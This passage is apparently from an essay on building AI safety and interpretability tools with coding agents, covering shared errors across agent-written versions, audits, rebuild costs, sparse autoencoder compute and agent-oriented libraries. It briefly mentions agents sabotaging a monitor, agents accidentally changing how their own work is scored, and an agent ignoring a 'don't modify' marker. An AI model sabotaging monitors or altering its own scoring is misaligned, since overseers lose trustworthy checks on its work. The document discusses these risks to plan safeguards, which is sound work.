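Instead of taking a majority vote, a safety team can investigate every disagreement, so that a shared error gets through only if all three versions have it. Suppose that the 18 versions with between 100 and 1,000 failures all made the circle mistake, the most common shared one. A random set of three from the 48 versions would include at least two of those 18 31% of the time, almost exactly as often as the majority vote went wrong. All three would come from the 18 only about 5% of the time, and only then would the mistake get past a team that investigated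 every disagreement.

Other results are less encouraging. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{\text{actual gain in reliability}}{\text{gain if failures were independent}}.$$

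It was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, but below 0.3 when all the versions came from the same model. Five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the versions had failed independently, it would have reached roughly 0.95. Cuadron and Gupta's ten agents also tended to fail together. On 16% of the 280 chains, all ten failed on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, you'd expect that to happen on less than one chain.

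However, agents that fail on the same problem may still give different wrong answers, and comparing their work would then show that something was wrong. Shared errors are most dangerous when the output is a yes or no, as in an evaluation that passes or fails a model, because two wrong versions then have to agree. The danger is smaller for a library that returns thousands of activations, since two versions with unrelated bugs will hardly ever produce the same wrong numbers.

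The most worrying errors come from habits that agents share. An agent rebuilding TransformerLens could easily do logit attribution on the raw weights, because Hugging Face supplies those, and three agents from three companies might all make this mistake and agree perfectly. One interpretability researcher reports having to steer agents back to the project's own methods about a quarter of the time, because they revert to the standard techniques in their training data. Different models have learned from much of the same text, so adding a fourth agent might not help.

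Sabotage may be less of a problem for this approach, because two companies' models seem less likely to sabotage a monitor in the same way than to misread a specification in the same way. The experiments above measured unintentional mistakes, so they can't confirm this.

Somebody also has to settle the disagreements. Ron and colleagues had a reference program that they treated as correct, but a team with three conflicting versions of a tool for a new architecture knows only that at least one is wrong.

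### People who can explain the tool

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the people instead of the code. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and question those responsible for it, who would have to explain its design, how it behaves and how it fails, without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depended on it until they could. The auditors wouldn't need to look at everything. If a fraction $f$ of the work would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

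$$1-(1-f)^n,$$

so 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a problem that affects a quarter of the work. A problem that affects 5% of it takes 90.

The proposal is for large AI companies, and nobody has tried it yet. A small safety group may not know any outsiders who could ask the right questions. The proposal may also demand more than some tools need. Philip Ewels never read RustQC line by line, and the comparison with the original programs gives users a better reason to trust it than his understanding of the code would. Understanding the code matters more when there is no such comparison.

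TransformerLens needs some of each, because its comparison with Hugging Face can't show whether a hook reads the right quantity. An auditor could ask a maintainer why the hooks for OLMo 2 read the quantities they do. If the maintainer can answer only that an agent chose them and the tests passed, users of those hooks are trusting the agent.

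## When to build a tool to last and when to plan on rewriting it

Each time somebody rewrites a library, a maintainer who could explain every hook in the old version has to learn it again. A rebuild requires this relearning as well as checking and computing. A team deciding how well to build a tool also has to guess how often it will rebuild it.

Let $R$ be the cost of one rebuild before coding agents. By the earlier formula, a rebuild now costs $R' = R\left[(1-c)+c/k\right]$. With $k=10$, that is 28% of the old cost if code was 80% of the work ($c=0.8$), and 73% if code was 30% ($c=0.3$).

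If a lasting design saves a fraction $f$ of the rebuild at each of $n$ shifts, the extra work $D$ pays when

$$n f R' > D.$$

Suppose a rebuild used to take 20 weeks, and the team expects two shifts. A lasting design would take 10 extra weeks and save half the time of each rebuild. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Situation | One rebuild | Saved over two shifts | Extra work now | Does lasting design pay? |
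|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | Yes |
| With agents, 30% code | 14.6 weeks | 14.6 weeks | 10 weeks | Yes |
| With agents, 80% code | 5.6 weeks | 5.6 weeks | 10 weeks | No |
| With agents, 80% code, and agents also help with the extra work | 5.6 weeks | 5.6 weeks | 2.8 weeks | Yes |

When the tool is mostly code, agents seem to make rewriting the better choice, but only if the extra work of building it to last still takes 10 weeks. That assumes agents can write the replacement but can't help with the lasting version. Making a tool general partly means writing code, such as a common interface and a bigger test suite. If 80% of the extra work is code too, agents cut it to 2.8 weeks and the lasting design is again the better choice. Whenever the extra work and the rebuild have the same share of code, agents shorten both by the same factor, so the better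 choice stays the same. In this example, the lasting design is better if at least 49% of the extra work is code.

It may well be less than that. Much of the extra work is deciding which changes to prepare for, and Naur warned that flexibility is wasted when the expected change doesn't come.

### What the simple version leaves out

The fraction $f$ can change when agents arrive, because a lasting design may save mostly code or mostly other work. Take the tool with 30% code, whose 20-week rebuild was 6 weeks of code and 14 of other work. Suppose the lasting design saved all the code and 4 weeks of the other work. With agents, the code takes only 0.6 weeks, so the design saves 4.6 weeks per shift, or 9.2 over two shifts, which is less than its 10 extra weeks. If it saved 10 weeks of checking instead, it would still save 20 weeks over two shifts. So it's more useful to ask what kind of work a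 design will save than how much.

There is also a reason to wait a little before building the lasting design. The team does the extra work now but saves time later, when agents will probably be better and rebuilding faster. Say the extra work is half code, so that it now takes 5.5 weeks, and the rebuild is 80% code. If $k$ stays at 10, the lasting design saves slightly more time than the extra work takes. If $k$ has reached 100 by the time the shifts come, it saves only 4.2 weeks, which is less than the extra work took. A team could build a quick version first and make it general at the first shift, when it has seen what changes, though it would then lose the savings from that shift.

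The estimates so far also include only the maintainers' time. If a rewrite broke TransformerLens' interface and each of the 500 or so repositories that rely on it took half a day to adapt, users would lose 250 working days, or 50 weeks. Even if agents did nine-tenths of that work, users would still lose 5 weeks, almost as long as the whole rebuild takes in the 80% case. Rewriting a script that one person uses for one paper creates no such work for others.

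A team can replace the invented numbers with rough measurements. It could give an agent last year's code, have it repeat a migration that people have already finished, and time the agent's writing and the human checking separately. The team could then compare the agent's version with the finished one. If the code is public, though, the agent may have seen the finished migration in training, which would make its result look better than a real rebuild.

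The code share varies a lot between safety tools. These are guesses for three of them, with code ten times cheaper:

| Tool | Code share (guess) | Rebuild cost left | Where most of the remaining cost lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a new architecture | 90% | 19% | Checking that hooks read the right quantities |
| Suite of sparse autoencoders | 20% | 82% | Computing and storage |
| Long-task evaluation | 20% | 82% | Task design and human baselines |

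### An adapter for a new architecture

An adapter is a good candidate for rewriting because much of it only records facts about a model. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* first lists settings such as the normalisation type and how the model encodes token positions.

"Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep", a batch of changes listed on GitCode, shows how little a new adapter can involve. It includes one for Marian, a family of 154 translation models. Marian arranges its layers like an older model, Bart, so the adapter mainly records the differences, such as Marian's fixed formula for token positions and the learned correction it adds to the final scores. A test compares the part with the correction against the original model.

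Adding the batch also required changes to code that other adapters share. The component for token positions was written as if its first input would always be a tensor (an array of numbers), but Marian passes it only the array's dimensions. Lasting design still makes sense for this shared code, because a mistake there can affect many models at once. The adapters can be quick and specific, as long as each is compared with the original.

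The shared layer spares the maintainers from reimplementing every architecture by hand. An agent could now write many of those reimplementations and test them against Hugging Face, so the new design probably saves less maintainer time than it would have in 2024. It still gives hundreds of projects one set of hook names, which agents haven't made any less useful.

### A suite of sparse autoencoders

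The resources reported for building sparse autoencoders are mostly computing and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports training more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its first release, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with over 30 million features in total. The work took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model.

Storage was expensive too. In Gemma 2 9B, a token's activations at one place in one layer are a list of 3,584 numbers, and each takes 4 bytes. For 8 billion tokens, that comes to

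$$8\times10^{9}\times 3584\times 4 \approx 1.1\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 100 tebibytes. Covering three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B models took about 17 pebibytes.

The second suite needed 110 petabytes and covered five sizes of Gemma 3. It included models that read several layers together, and the computing for such models normally grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used a more efficient method that made the growth roughly linear, and started these models from the single-layer ones they had already trained. Even so, they trained the most demanding kind, which covers every layer, only for the two smallest Gemma models.

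Trained weights describe one model, so better engineering can't make them last, but the training recipe lasted well. McDougall and colleagues adapted the first release's training code and kept its method of shuffling data, its learning rate and its batch size. They changed the sparsity penalty and increased it to full strength over 50,000 steps instead of 10,000. A team that expects to train again should therefore put its effort into the training code, a record of which settings worked, and the tests, and expect to replace the weights.

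The recipe is worth keeping because finding good settings can cost more than the final training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports the compute used by a much smaller project, which trained transcoders. These are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they learn to imitate a feed-forward step instead of rebuilding activations. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Earlier experiments on a single layer took about 300 hours. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the full set would cost $420 and the experiments $900. Evaluation added more, including about 75 hours to store activations for one test.

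A single-layer transcoder usually took about 3 hours to train, so a small team could plan to train only the ones it needs for each new model. But Lieberum and colleagues argue that ambitious projects, such as tracing a computation through the whole model, need autoencoders at every layer.

They also had to choose between storing activations and generating them again, a small version of the choice between keeping a tool and rebuilding it. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once, so storage is cheaper for a team that expects to retrain even once in that time. Generating activations during training is better if the team already knows the exact settings it wants or can't read the data from disk fast enough.

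### A long-task evaluation

Most of a long-task evaluation remains usable after a change of software. When METR moved to Inspect, it kept most of its old tasks, and its human baselines stayed valid because a new harness doesn't change how long a task takes a person. Building one to last means keeping the tasks in a widely used format, saving every timing and transcript as well as the averages, and keeping most tasks private.

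Improving models shorten a task's useful life, and a good format doesn't help with that. If the longest tasks take people $t$ hours, current models have a time horizon of $h$ hours, and horizons double every $T$ months, models will reach the longest tasks after

$$T\log_2\!\left(\frac{t}{h}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

With $T=4$, tasks four times as long as the current horizon last 8 months, and tasks sixteen times as long last 16 months. Doubling the suite's life from 8 to 16 months therefore takes four times as many hours of human baselines per task. METR would eventually need the longer tasks to keep measuring, but it gains little by paying for them early, because they may leak or turn out to test the wrong skills. It makes more sense to build the records and procedures to last and to buy long tasks in small batches.

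### Libraries that agents use

Some researchers think agents make lasting libraries more valuable, because agents use them too. Goodfire found that agents work best with well-written, well-documented software, which teams should have been building for people anyway. An agent that calls a tested function also leaves less new code for a person to check.

There is some direct evidence that agents struggle without this help. The group that advised postponing big engineering projects in 2025 found that agents kept misusing NNsight, an interpretability library, even when given working examples. It proposed several remedies, including putting a whole package into one file that an agent can read and writing guides based on agents' own mistakes. To make such a guide, one agent tries real tasks with the package and records what it misunderstood. A second agent with no memory of that work then tests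 the guide.

The researcher who had to steer agents back to the project's own tools about a quarter of the time says that standing documentation helps, but evidently the agents still needed that much correction with it in place. Without the corrections, they might have produced a series of analyses that each used a slightly different standard method.

The best measurement comes from Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*. One agent writes a library from a description of what it must do. Three less capable agents then use it to write programs, with 242 programming problems across 15 kinds of library. If a program passes a fraction $q$ of its tests and $\rho$ measures how short and simple it is compared with an expert's version, with a maximum of 1, its score is

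$$100\,q^2\rho.$$

Agents scored 46.6 on average with an established library written by people and 34.4 without one. They passed about the same share of tests either way (85.4% with the library and 86.4% without it), but their programs were simpler with the library. The average $\rho$ was 0.615 with the library and 0.463 without it, which corresponds to programs about 1.6 and 2.2 times the size of the expert's. Using the library cost more, at $0.24 per problem instead of $0.10, presumably because agents had to read it.

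For a safety team, shorter programs matter because people have to check them. Suppose people and agents will write $m$ analyses with a library, and each takes $v$ less human time to check because of it. The condition for building it to last becomes

$$n f R' + m v > D.$$

For the tool that is 80% code, the lasting design takes 10 extra weeks of work and saves 5.6 weeks. If the library also saves one hour of checking on each of 200 analyses, that adds 5 weeks, and the total savings of 10.6 weeks exceed the extra work. Faster coding doesn't reduce $v$ much, because $v$ is time that people spend reading.

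A library can save time only if agents use it. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a short instruction to use the library and write little code, it never opened the library in 24% of runs. It mostly searched for function names it expected to find, so it missed functions it didn't remember. Fuller instructions raised the average $\rho$ from 0.487 to 0.604. An interpretability library is less familiar than the popular packages in this test, so agents would probably miss more of it.

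The same study also provides a good argument for rebuilding. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote libraries that scored 48.9, better than the established ones, for about $10 each. At that price, a team might as well have a new one written whenever it needs one. However, in 11 of the 15 cases the agents reproduced the established library's design, which they had probably learned from public code. They did much worse in Haskell, a less common programming language, where agents using agent-written libraries scored lower than agents with no library about 70% of the time. A tool for reading a new kind of model has no established design to reproduce, so we can infer little about its cost from the $10 figure.

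Some interpretability libraries are already designed for agents. Seer starts an isolated computer with the model and files an experiment needs, and an agent works there in a notebook the researcher can watch. In a stricter mode, the agent can call only the functions the researcher has made available. mlxterp's *Agentic Interpretability Guide* describes a project with the researcher's set-up file, an experiment file that the agent edits, and an append-only log. The set-up file holds the model and the measures of success, so the agent isn't supposed to change how its own work is scored. The 2025 group had seen agents change their scoring by accident while fixing errors. The guide marks the set-up file "don't modify", but an agent could presumably ignore that unless somebody also locked the file.

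These libraries may not last long themselves. Seer's funding application on Manifund lists the risks that researchers will stay with Claude Code and a notebook, that its one main author will burn out, and that Modal, the cloud company it depends on, will change its prices or software. Coordinal's tools for managing agents lost out to general products, much as Seer could lose out to Claude Code. The labelling example in mlxterp's guide still uses a Claude model from May 2025.

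### Whether better models still need the library

*SEAR* (2026), a study outside AI safety, suggests that the advantage shrinks as models improve. It had agents write programs that control robots, some with a library of code carried over from earlier tasks and others without one.

| Model | With library | No library | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 67.3 | 52.3 | +15.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0 | 66.6 | +12.4 |
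| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.9 | 59.2 | +10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5 | 88.5 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.4 | 82.0 | −0.6 |

The two strongest models gained almost nothing from the libraries on average. This may be partly because Opus 5 already scored over 92 on four of the five task sets without a library, which left little room to improve. On the fifth and hardest set, the library raised its score from 62.8 to 71.1. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse with the library on that set, so difficulty alone doesn't explain when a library helps. The agents wrote these libraries for their own use, and the results may differ for a documented interpretability library that many people share.

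Orlanski and colleagues found, however, that more capable models made better use of established libraries without detailed instructions, and that Opus 5.5 did best. So a stronger model may need a library less but still get more out of using one.

Some of what people now write for agents will probably become useless, but not all of it. TransformerLens has a file of instructions for coding agents, including a rule never to dismiss a failing test as "pre-existing". A better model might not need that rule. The file also describes choices the maintainers made. The library contains two systems, new work should use the newer one, and the newer one runs on the raw Hugging Face weights. An agent that doesn't know this can easily get the wrong attributions, however good it is at writing code.
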